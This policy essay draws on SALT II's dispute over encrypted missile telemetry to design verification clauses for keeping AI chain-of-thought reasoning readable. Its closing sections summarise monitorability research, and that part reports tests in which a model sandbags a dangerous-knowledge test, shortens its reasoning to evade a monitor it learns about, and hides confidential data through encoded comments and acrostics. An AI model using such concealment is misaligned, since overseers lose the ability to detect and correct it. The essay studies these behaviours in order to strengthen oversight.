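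To support its case, the administration released data on an SS-18 that American sensors had tracked from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka peninsula in April 1979. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* says the sensors did this without the Iranian posts. The tracking showed that the United States could still follow a missile across the Soviet Union, but it was weaker evidence about throw-weight because a radar track does not record fuel flow.

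Brown also pointed out that a new missile needed about a decade of development and 20 to 30 test flights, so the Soviet Union could not hide one by escaping notice a few times. Milburn and Watman made a similar argument by dividing a secret missile programme into development, testing, production and deployment, and supposing that the United States had only an even chance of detecting each. The chance of missing all four was then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. This assumes the four chances are independent, but a method that hides one stage might also hide another. The estimate also applies to an entire secret missile programme, which is much easier to detect than a small change to a known missile.

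Senator John Glenn wanted to vote for the treaty but worried about small changes of that kind. Time reported that he considered asking the Soviet Union to announce all its tests in advance, so that ships, planes and satellites could be in position. Such notice would have replaced some of the warning the Iranian posts had given.

### What encryption hid and what it left visible

An analyst can still recognise an encrypted broadcast as telemetry and match it to a flight that radars are tracking, but it is harder to match each channel to a measurement. Unencrypted channels contain familiar shapes, such as the rising acceleration curve and the sudden drop in pressure at shutdown. Encrypted channels look random, so an analyst who finds random data where those shapes should be has good reason to suspect encryption.

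*Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* shows that American newspapers knew within roughly a month that the Soviet Union had encoded signals from an SS-18 test in December 1978. But an official told Robinson that the data were almost impossible to decipher because the Soviet Union used a one-time code, whose key is never reused.

Analysts did sometimes decode the telemetry. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation sceptical of the SALT agreements, describes one such case involving the SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. From the results, analysts believed it had flown with some 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it could have reached intercontinental range. This did not establish a breach, because the missile would have had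 to be modified to reach that range.

To judge whether encrypted channels carried data relevant to the treaty, analysts could probably use Brandwein's method in reverse, listing the measurements that any flight requires and checking which were missing from the unencrypted channels. They could also compare the flight with earlier tests of the same missile, if they knew what those tests had broadcast unencrypted. Pike and Rich report that SS-18 tests in July and December 1978 encoded, for the first time, information that would have helped to determine throw-weight and the characteristics of the reentry vehicles.

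A new missile had no earlier flights for comparison. Pike and Rich cite reported encryption levels of 30 to 98 per cent on new Soviet missiles in the early 1980s, but the percentage alone does not show how much the encryption hindered verification. Encrypting a third of a missile's channels, including acceleration and fuel flow, would have made it harder to check than encrypting far more but leaving those two clear. One of Robinson's officials doubted that anyone could be certain an encrypted channel was irrelevant. He said that without fuel-flow data, range, launch-weight and throw-weight would all be hard to determine. Milburn and Watman, who favoured the treaty, replied in effect that fuel flow was only one way to calculate them.

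Other methods of concealment left fewer traces. Robinson's sources described a "tape bucket", a recoverable capsule of the kind that START I later restricted. A missile that used one might broadcast little data, leaving monitors little to identify as encrypted. Even an unencrypted signal could be too faint to use. *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), a memo the US National Reconnaissance Office wrote during the START negotiations, recommended that the Soviet Union maintain its existing transmission power and signal settings. Otherwise the office's spy satellites might not meet the treaty's verification requirements.

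### Delays and errors

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) was more cautious than advocates on either side. The committee found that the United States could monitor most limits on the number of weapons with high or high-moderate confidence, and most limits on their qualities with high to moderate confidence, but a few of the latter only with low confidence. Changes in Soviet practice that the treaty allowed could make the qualitative limits much harder to check.

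The committee also recalled that analysts had overestimated Soviet missile numbers during the "missile gap" scare and later underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying some weapons. They did not foresee that the Soviets could fit the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The Heritage Foundation gives volumes of about 100 cubic metres for the SS-19 and 69 for the SS-11, an increase of some 45 per cent. The 1972 agreement let each side enlarge its silos by 10 to 15 per cent. Enlarging both depth and diameter by 15 per cent would increase a silo's volume by about 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

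The claim that analysts needed more than two years to establish the SS-19's characteristics is best treated as unconfirmed. The Senate committee's findings describe the surprise but give no such period, and the Heritage Foundation says only that the replacement of the SS-11 was established in early 1975. The better-documented failure was in prediction, because American negotiators had assumed that a limit on silos would also limit the missiles inside them.

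To reduce such surprises, the committee wanted outside experts to work out ways of cheating. The experts would be told only as much about American monitoring as the Soviet Union probably knew. Intelligence agencies could then list the warning signs for each scenario and look for them.

### A five per cent limit on an uncertain baseline

SALT II limited new types of missile, so it needed a rule for telling them from modified versions of older ones. A modified missile did not count as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight all stayed within five per cent of the original's. According to Pike and Rich, the negotiators chose that margin partly because smaller changes would be hard to detect remotely.

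Analysts could apply the margin only if they had measured the original missile well. In 1983 the Soviet Union tested the SS-25 and described it as a modernised SS-13, a missile it had first tested in 1965. The United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight and throw-weight. The Soviet Union also heavily encrypted the SS-25's telemetry, which made the newer missile harder to measure, and American ships in the Bering Sea were reportedly not operating during at least one test.

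Suppose, for illustration, that analysts estimate the old missile's throw-weight at 1,000 kilograms and could be wrong by up to ten per cent, so the true figure lies between 900 and 1,100. Suppose they also know that the modified missile's throw-weight is exactly 1,100 kilograms.

| True throw-weight of the old missile | Range the five per cent rule allows | Result for a modified missile of 1,100 kg |
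|---|---|---|
| 900 kg | 855 to 945 kg | 22 per cent heavier, a breach |
| 1,000 kg | 950 to 1,050 kg | 10 per cent heavier, a breach |
| 1,100 kg | 1,045 to 1,155 kg | No change, in compliance |

The analysts cannot tell which row is true, so they cannot prove a breach. They could prove one only if the modified missile weighed more than 1,155 kilograms or less than 855, because such a weight would be outside the allowed range whatever the old missile weighed.

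No measurement could prove compliance either. Suppose the old missile was estimated to weigh 1,000 kilograms, and the modified one weighs exactly that. The modified missile would be 11 per cent heavier than the old one if the old one actually weighed 900 kilograms, and 9 per cent lighter if it weighed 1,100. Either difference would be a violation. A measurement could guarantee compliance only if the uncertainty about the old missile's weight were no more than five per cent.

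Encryption widens the gap further. If analysts could measure the modified missile only to within ten per cent, they could be sure it was too heavy only if their estimate exceeded about 1,283 kilograms. They might still judge a breach likely at a lower estimate, because large errors are less probable than small ones. But the Soviet Union could reply that the analysts had misjudged the old missile, as it did when the Reagan administration questioned the SS-25.

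Pike and Rich thought the uncertainty tolerable because the SS-25 posed no new threat to American security. Perry, writing earlier at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, had worried more about ambiguity. He argued that slow, small-scale evasion would be hard to identify and that a democracy might be unable to respond firmly without clear evidence. Milburn and Watman answered this kind of concern by saying that a government could act on reasonable suspicion, without courtroom proof. How much doubt to accept was a political decision. War on the Rocks makes the same point about the nuclear test ban talks, where neither side's preferred number of inspections came from a technical expert.

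### What this means for a drafter

Within weeks of a flight, American monitors could tell that the Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry. To prove that a missile had exceeded the throw-weight limit, they needed the readings that the encryption hid and a reliable figure for the older missile. Under SALT II's test of harm, the accuser therefore had to prove something about data it had never seen.

A flat ban like START I's avoids this problem. If the parties insist on a test of harm, they can list the measurements that matter and exchange baseline values when the agreement begins. But such a list reveals which data each side's monitors rely on. Pike and Rich say this is why the American government hesitated to discuss telemetry in detail during the SALT II talks.

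The missile record offers no direct evidence about AI, but inspectors there would probably face the same gap. They could establish that a developer had withheld a model's chain of thought and still not know whether the model had been reasoning about something the agreement prohibited.

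## Settling disputes over intent and harm: the record of accusations

The SALT clauses left the two governments to settle between themselves whether concealment was deliberate and whether it impeded verification. In the 1970s they resolved disputes over roofs, nets and radars fairly well. They could not resolve the dispute over encrypted telemetry, largely because the United States could prove harm only by revealing what its own antennas could and could not pick up.

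### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty provided for the Standing Consultative Commission, and the two governments set it up in December 1972. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no neutral member, so a complaint ended only when both sides accepted an outcome or one side dropped it.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains secret testimony by two American commissioners and a State Department account of the complaints each side had made under the 1972 SALT I agreements. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst, served as commissioner from 1973 to 1976, and Robert Buchheim succeeded him. Buchheim said that the commission spent most of its time on practical work, such as agreeing how to dismantle old launchers. He said the rest was split about equally between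 complaints about each side, because the Soviet side insisted on a rough balance. If its own activities began to dominate the agenda, it would find something for the Americans to defend.

American intelligence agencies and policy officials studied each suspicious activity, and the president decided whether to raise it. The first complaints reached the commission in a special session in early 1975.

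The commission met in private, and neither commissioner could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Both Americans thought this made the exchanges more candid, because a side could ask about something odd without newspapers calling it a violation. But Senator Edmund Muskie said the American public would sooner believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that the commission had resolved everything.

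### Complaints about concealment under SALT I

The table draws on the State Department's account, except for the Soviet reply about submarine yards, which comes from the Heritage Foundation.

| Complaint | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet concealment of strategic weapons work grew in 1974 | Covering work areas in submarine yards was an old practice, which the agreement allowed | Washington concluded in early 1975 that concealment was no longer growing |
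| In 1977 a large net hid a Soviet test silo during conversion | The agreement did not cover this activity | The Soviet side later removed the net |
| In 1973 the Soviet Union began building silos of a new design | They were launch-control posts | Washington accepted this in 1977 |
| The Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar, part of the SA-5 system, against ballistic missiles | It had run no such tests, and the treaty allowed radars for range safety | The radar activity stopped soon after the complaint |
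| American shelters hid Minuteman missile silos | They kept off the weather | The United States shrank them in 1977 and gave them up in 1979 |
| The United States had not fully dismantled 177 old Atlas and Titan launchers | They were obsolete before 1972 and hard to reactivate | Discussion ended in 1975, and SALT II exempted them |

Graybeal thought the Soviets had only one legitimate complaint, about the shelters over Minuteman silos. Until 1972, American crews worked on the silos under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, they used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The Americans based their defence on intent, saying the shelters were there for the weather.

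The two sides never agreed on the purpose of the shelters. In early 1977 they agreed that neither should cover a silo in a way that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviet side said the shelters still blocked its view. In November 1978 it added that they made it harder to tell Minuteman II missiles, which carried one warhead, from Minuteman IIIs, which carried several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979 but maintained that it had never broken the agreement.

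The Soviet side also gave way in practice without conceding any legal point. Buchheim said that whenever the United States had raised a concern, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the worry. The Heritage Foundation was less reassured, pointing out that the Soviet Union had run more than a dozen of the disputed radar tests before the formal American complaint, enough to collect the data it wanted.

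Only one complaint led to an admitted breach. Procedures the commission agreed in 1974 required the Soviet Union to dismantle old launchers within four months of sending replacement submarines on sea trials. In early 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 launchers and said so before the Americans could raise the matter. It accepted an American demand to begin no more sea trials until it had caught up. The State Department recorded that the Soviet side met its new deadline of 1 June, though the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the work continued until October. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of. The rule specified a number and a date, so neither side had to argue about motives or harm.

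No such rule covered the SS-19 missile. The Soviet side had refused in 1972 to define a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own definition. When the much larger SS-19 replaced the SS-11, the United States could complain only that the missile was inconsistent with that announcement. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that such statements did not bind the Soviet Union and that silence did not mean agreement. A one-sided statement could also help the accused. The American delegation had said in 1972 that it would not object to radars used for range safety, and the Soviet side later defended the SA-5 radar as serving that purpose.

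### The telemetry bargain of 1978

Encryption was already an issue under SALT I. In July 1979 the State Department said that encoding test data would violate the 1972 agreement if it impeded verification, but that it had not done so up to then. It is less clear whether the United States had formally complained. Robinson reported that the United States had raised encryption in the commission, but the State Department's list of American complaints does not mention encryption separately, though the general complaint about concealment may have covered it.

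The SALT II talks already covered deliberate concealment by early 1977, when the Americans brought up the net over the test silo. Telemetry became an urgent issue after Soviet missile tests over the Pacific in July 1978. According to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the warheads' data. That October, the Soviets reportedly rejected a written understanding on which data a party could scramble. Turner, the director of central intelligence, then pressed for a total ban.

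Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in December 1978. By then Gromyko had accepted in principle that neither side should deny telemetry if this impeded verification. But in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance (1978) reported on 22 December that Gromyko had not acknowledged that denying telemetry could ever impede verification, or withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it. On that reading, the Soviet Union could accept the ban and still encrypt all its telemetry. Gromyko said that the Standing Consultative Commission could consider any disputes.

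The next day, Vance tried to close the gap by telling Gromyko in private that the practice of 29 July, evidently the encryption in that month's missile test, would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) reports that Gromyko "did not contradict" him and would recommend the revised clause to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. The only agreed example of a breach therefore rested on Gromyko's silence, and the SS-19 affair had already shown that such silence was unreliable.

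The encrypted SS-18 test of December 1978 took place while Vance and Gromyko were meeting. The U.S. government then warned Moscow that it would treat such encryption as a violation once the new treaty applied. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reports that Moscow had not replied when the story appeared, and that officials in Washington were arguing over how the administration had handled the issue.

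General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, had wanted no encryption at all. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he calls the compromise a "Catch 22". He says the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include what the Americans wanted in those provisions, so he concluded that the promise was meaningless.

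Rowny opposed the treaty, and his description is exaggerated. Telemetry helped to check some of SALT II's limits, including the one on throw-weight, so the clause did protect some data. But Gromyko had avoided admitting that it protected any.

### Why proving harm meant revealing secrets

To show that encryption in a particular test had impeded verification of the throw-weight limit, Washington would first have to show that throw-weight could be calculated from measurements such as acceleration, which rocket engineers already knew. It would then have to show that the encrypted channels carried those measurements, which would reveal to Moscow how well American analysts could tell encrypted channels apart. Finally, it would have to show that no radar, ship or satellite had supplied an equally good estimate, which would reveal where American coverage had gaps.

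In 1979, Graybeal warned that discussions of telemetry in the commission would be among the most dangerous under SALT II, because each answer could lead the Americans down a "slippery slope" towards revealing which channels they knew about and needed. He also thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

The Soviet side later asked the question he feared. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985), a Washington Times article, described a secret 1984 American report on an exchange about the SS-25 missile. The Soviet commissioner denied concealing data and asked the Americans to specify what information they could not pick up. They refused because the answer would have revealed the limits of their equipment. According to the same report, no other sources were normally available for the missing data on the SS-24, the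 SS-25 and a new submarine missile. The clause required this evidence of harm, but Washington would not present it.

Whether the question was a sincere request or an attempt to gather intelligence, it was reasonable under the treaty, since a party that could encrypt only some of its data needed to know which data that was. Answering it could expose gaps. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, told Gertz that a government that knew which channel its rival was watching could also alter what it sent there.

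Graybeal nevertheless defended the vague wording. He argued that a precise limit invites the other side to design around it, while a general one leaves more room to challenge what that side does. Vague wording did make complaints easier to raise, but it made those about telemetry much harder to win, because the accused could always ask which data the accuser had in mind.

If the treaty had listed protected measurements, the accuser would not have had to prove that other sources were inadequate. The accuser would still have had to show that an encrypted channel carried a listed measurement, unless the treaty also required each party to broadcast those measurements unencrypted.

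### The findings of the 1980s

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, but it never entered into force. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. The two governments promised to respect its terms anyway, which left the status of its telemetry clause uncertain.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report, with encryption among its subjects, that charged the Soviet Union with seven arms control violations. According to the secret report that Gertz described, encryption impaired America's ability to verify SALT II's rules on new and modernised missiles, and the United States had warned that the practice was a serious obstacle to any new agreement. The Soviet commissioner denied the accusation on the facts and also argued that neither side had strict obligations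 under SALT II because the United States had not ratified it.

Americans disagreed about whether the charge had been proved. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* argued that encryption broke both the 1972 agreements and Brezhnev's commitment to comply with SALT II. The claim about the 1972 agreements conflicts with the State Department's 1979 judgement, although the Soviet Union encrypted more in the following years. Pike and Rich, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thought that the Soviet Union was obviously exploiting loopholes, but that few if any of the administration's charges could be proved. They added that accusing another state of violating a treaty one has refused to ratify is "a tricky business".

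Officials also disagreed among themselves, though less about encryption than about other matters. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a set of papers prepared for the commission's autumn session, describes the executive branch as "highly fractured". The State Department wanted to negotiate over a Soviet proposal on dismantling submarine launchers, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs wanted to decline, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to wait. On encryption, all the agencies agreed to press the complaint and on how to do it. Their agreement on policy does not show that every agency thought the evidence conclusive.

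The same document lists Soviet complaints that the United States had yet to answer, on subjects including early-warning radars, missile-defence research and the dismantling of Titan II launchers. Both sides had brought lists of complaints in the 1970s as well.

The two governments were also losing the privacy that had helped them before. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the first Reagan administration played down the commission's role and that accusations in the press further limited its usefulness. Reagan raised noncompliance directly with Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reproduces his conclusion that the Soviet Union had still not corrected its violations or adequately explained itself.

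The separate charge that the Soviet Union violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how far a finding could depend on politics. The treaty limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and the estimates depended on a correction for the difference in geology between the Soviet and American test sites. Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six agencies split evenly in 1987. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not.

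Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. In 1988 the two countries allowed a direct measurement at the Soviet test site. The result supported the geophysicists who had argued for a larger correction, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes the administration had politicised the finding to resist Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He had taken one side in the argument, but the withdrawal supports his position on the science.

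No comparable measurement ever settled the dispute over encryption. In 1993 the American government sent Congress a retrospective report on Soviet compliance. Hafemeister does not include encryption among the report's most clear-cut violations, which were a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty and the SS-25, judged to be a forbidden second new type of missile.

### Four explanations for the clause's weakness

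Much of the difficulty in settling these disputes came from vague wording, which let the Soviet side deny that telemetry mattered. The INF Treaty of 1987 was far more detailed than SALT, which did not prevent breaches but made most of them easier to recognise and correct. Complaints still arose over missiles parked in the wrong place, errors in declared data and nearly 200 improper movements of missiles on their launchers. Hafemeister describes most of these as sloppiness, which the Soviet side corrected, or as disagreements over procedure.

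Some evidence supports the charge of bad faith. The Soviet Union encrypted an SS-18 test in the month its foreign minister accepted the clause, and it encrypted heavily for years afterwards. But it had also taken down a net, stopped a radar programme and admitted missing a deadline. Graybeal thought that the Soviet side respected the letter of an agreement and cared little for its "spirit", which he called an American invention. His view fits both sets of facts, and it implies that such a government will do whatever the text allows.

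Graybeal knew of no SALT I complaint that the United States had been unable to raise and defend in the commission because it had to protect its sources. American officials could describe a net or a radar without revealing much about how they had detected it. The difficulty was specific to telemetry, because proving a violation of that clause partly meant showing what the accuser could not see.

There was also no agreed penalty for violations. In 1972 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said that evading the agreement would endanger the whole relationship between the two countries. Carter said in 1979 that any violation would be grounds for rejecting the treaty entirely. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) replied that a president who had worked hard for a treaty would be unlikely to abandon it over a violation he could call minor. Reagan's response to violations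 partly supports this. In June 1985 he accused the Soviet Union of violations, but he kept to the unratified treaty and asked the Pentagon to study countermeasures.

The harm test, combined with secrecy, best explains why the United States could not prove its case. Vague wording made the problem worse, but a more precise clause would have had the same problem if it still required proof of harm. The lack of ratification and of a penalty explains why the Soviet Union had so little reason to stop after the United States accused it.

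### What START I changed

Under START I's flat ban on encryption, an accuser had to show only that a signal was encrypted and that no exception applied, and did not have to prove intent or harm. The testing party also had to provide tapes and an acceleration profile, so the recipient could complain about a missing item without describing its own intercepts.

The remaining arguments were narrower. A party could still claim that the encrypted data came from the front section after separation, or that the flight fell within its annual quota. Both claims concern what happened on a given flight, and the treaty supplied numbers and definitions for checking them.

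There is little public evidence about how often the parties disputed encryption under START I, so we have to judge the improvement mainly from the treaty's text. The end of the Cold War would also deserve some of the credit for any easing of disputes. The treaty listed no penalties, which suggests that its drafters expected more from a rule that was easy to apply than from a threat.

### Burden of proof, intent and judgement in an AI clause

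Applying this record to AI reasoning is again an extrapolation. A state that accuses a rival's developer of hiding a model's reasoning would face a problem similar to the one the United States faced. To prove that the concealment impeded verification, it might have to reveal how its monitors read chains of thought and which kinds of misconduct they miss. A developer could then train its models to evade those monitors.

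The Heritage Foundation argued in 1978 that a party which conceals something should bear the burden of proving that the hidden activity is legal. Without limits, that rule would let a state demand a rival's trade secrets just by making an accusation, much as Graybeal feared that the Soviet side would use the commission to collect intelligence. Dividing the burden would be safer. The accuser would have to establish an observable fact specified in the clause, such as missing records or a model that fails an agreed test of legibility. The developer would then have to explain or correct it.

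A developer that cannot read its model's latent reasoning cannot show that the reasoning was harmless. The clause should therefore require something the developer can supply, such as evidence that the model's design stays within an agreed limit. Behavioural tests raise the same question of who must prove what, so the parties would need to agree on the pass marks beforehand.

The Minuteman shelters suggest that intent should not decide whether a practice has to change. The United States maintained throughout that the shelters were only protection from the weather, and it still removed them. An AI clause could require a developer to restore legibility whatever the reason for its loss, with the parties considering intent only when they decide how to respond. Repeated or hidden breaches would justify a stronger response.

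A joint commission is a sensible place to begin settling disputes, and privacy would help a developer admit a fault early. But two national delegations can disagree indefinitely, as they did over telemetry. The accusing government is not a neutral judge of its own evidence either. Senator Glenn worried in 1979 that an administration that had put a great deal into selling a treaty would play down violations, and Hafemeister watched a later administration overstate them.

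The test-ban dispute suggests that a technical panel could carry out a measurement both sides had agreed on in advance and report the result, leaving governments to decide what to do about it. States may resist even that much outside judgement, since the missile treaties gave no neutral body the power to rule. If so, they could at least agree on the test, who runs it and a deadline for the result.

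The clause should also specify a milder first response than withdrawal. When the Soviet Union fell behind on dismantling in 1976, it agreed to start no more submarine trials until it had caught up. Likewise, if one model's reasoning stopped being legible, its developer could hold back the next model until it had fixed the first. Such a pause would be a more believable threat than withdrawal, because the accuser would lose much less by insisting on it.

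## Establishing what the clause would protect: how monitorable AI reasoning is now

A clause protecting chains of thought is worth negotiating only if overseers learn things from reading them that they could not learn from a model's actions. In 2025 there was good evidence that overseers did. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported that their newest models were harder to monitor, and OpenAI expected the decline to continue. Overseers can still catch a great deal by reading a chain of thought, mainly when the task requires the model to reason at length.

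### The case in 2025

Korbak and colleagues based their 2025 position paper on the idea that dangerous tasks tend to be difficult. AI systems at the time probably could not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, or copy themselves out of a developer's control unnoticed. A system that could would probably need elaborate planning, so it would have to write much of the plan down. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper, and that developers now file such reports with the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

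The argument weakens if models become more dangerous while needing less text, and this has begun to happen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability and reports that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests of December 2025

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, one model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations are of three kinds:

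- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, and ask whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

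*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the suite, scores the monitor by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 80 per cent of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

OpenAI found most frontier models fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought (CoT) did much better in almost every setting than monitors given only actions and final outputs, and longer CoTs were usually easier to monitor. Some results were weak, including very low scores on a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its judgement to please the user.

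Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, appeared to have a mild effect on monitorability. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found gains and linked them to models settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. But it found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, the ones that would matter most for a treaty.

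OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computing power when it runs, and may mean slightly lower performance. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so some differences could be due to chance.

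### The controllability study of March 2026

A model that can choose what its chain of thought (CoT) reveals can mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability, called CoT controllability. The researchers could not easily recreate every motive a model might have for hiding something, so they tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning. They built over 13,000 tasks by pairing problems from established benchmarks with instructions such as to write the CoT only in lower case or to avoid a certain keyword.

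Thirteen models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent on the test. Models often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control, and reinforcement learning cut one open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised control only slightly.

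OpenAI called the result reassuring but said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Astra scored far higher on control six months later.

### The report about Astra's design

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) brought the looped design to public attention. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, explained that the design was attractive because, in some studies, looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

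The first reactions were severe. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects many of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", though he thought the amount of hidden reasoning was probably limited. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

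About four hours after the story broke, Pachocki made his statement comparing Astra's depth of computation with GPT-4's. He said he wanted to stop confused reporting from starting a race towards models nobody could monitor. The statement changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad, but he called the clarification "great news".

Other specialists had doubted that looping was so alarming. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed to Nanbeige, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice, which makes it much like an ordinary model with 44 layers. Another commentator said he would worry more if Astra did the equivalent of about a hundred full passes before writing each token.

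Those who remained worried were concerned about later models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that a company with this technique could massively increase the looping. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that competitors might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

The policy analyst Dean Ball saw a lesson about verification in how people were settling a technical question on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared them to investors who have to argue over a company's finances without audited accounts. The table separates what OpenAI confirmed from what others reported.

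| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth, or looping | A press report citing an unnamed source. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which comes close to confirmation |
| Its depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, without published specifications |
| Its CoT is substantially less monitorable than earlier models' | OpenAI's system card |
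| It can do much more without a CoT | OpenAI's system card, and a separate British government test |
| Changes in design did not cause its greater control over its CoT | OpenAI's own judgement, in which it is "quite confident" |
| OpenAI did not intend it to write out less reasoning | OpenAI's statement to the press |

The last claim comes from Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). That claim would have mattered under SALT II, which banned only deliberate concealment. Davies and Bearman wrote in the autumn, in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the looped design. They added that no developer had confirmed using latent reasoning (architectures that can bypass text) in a frontier model.

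### What tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything.

When nobody asked Astra to hide anything, most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter CoTs. Astra's CoTs were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared CoTs of the same length. One exception was a set of health questions in which adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its CoT gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion.

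Monitoring actions alone worked better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was less skilled at hiding what it did. Both models smuggled out confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

Astra's control over its chain of thought (CoT) had grown sharply. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction for its CoT 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. It could fill the CoT with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answer a history question correctly. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

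OpenAI then checked whether Astra could use this control to evade monitors:

- It told Astra to break into a decoy server. A monitor reading only the CoT caught every successful attack until the researchers mentioned that such a monitor existed. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that saw everything still caught them all.
- It told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous knowledge, and to avoid detection. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A monitor reading the CoT recognised under 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.
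- It told Astra to solve hard maths problems secretly while doing programming work. Each problem needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that saw everything, and was looking for irrelevant maths, always noticed.

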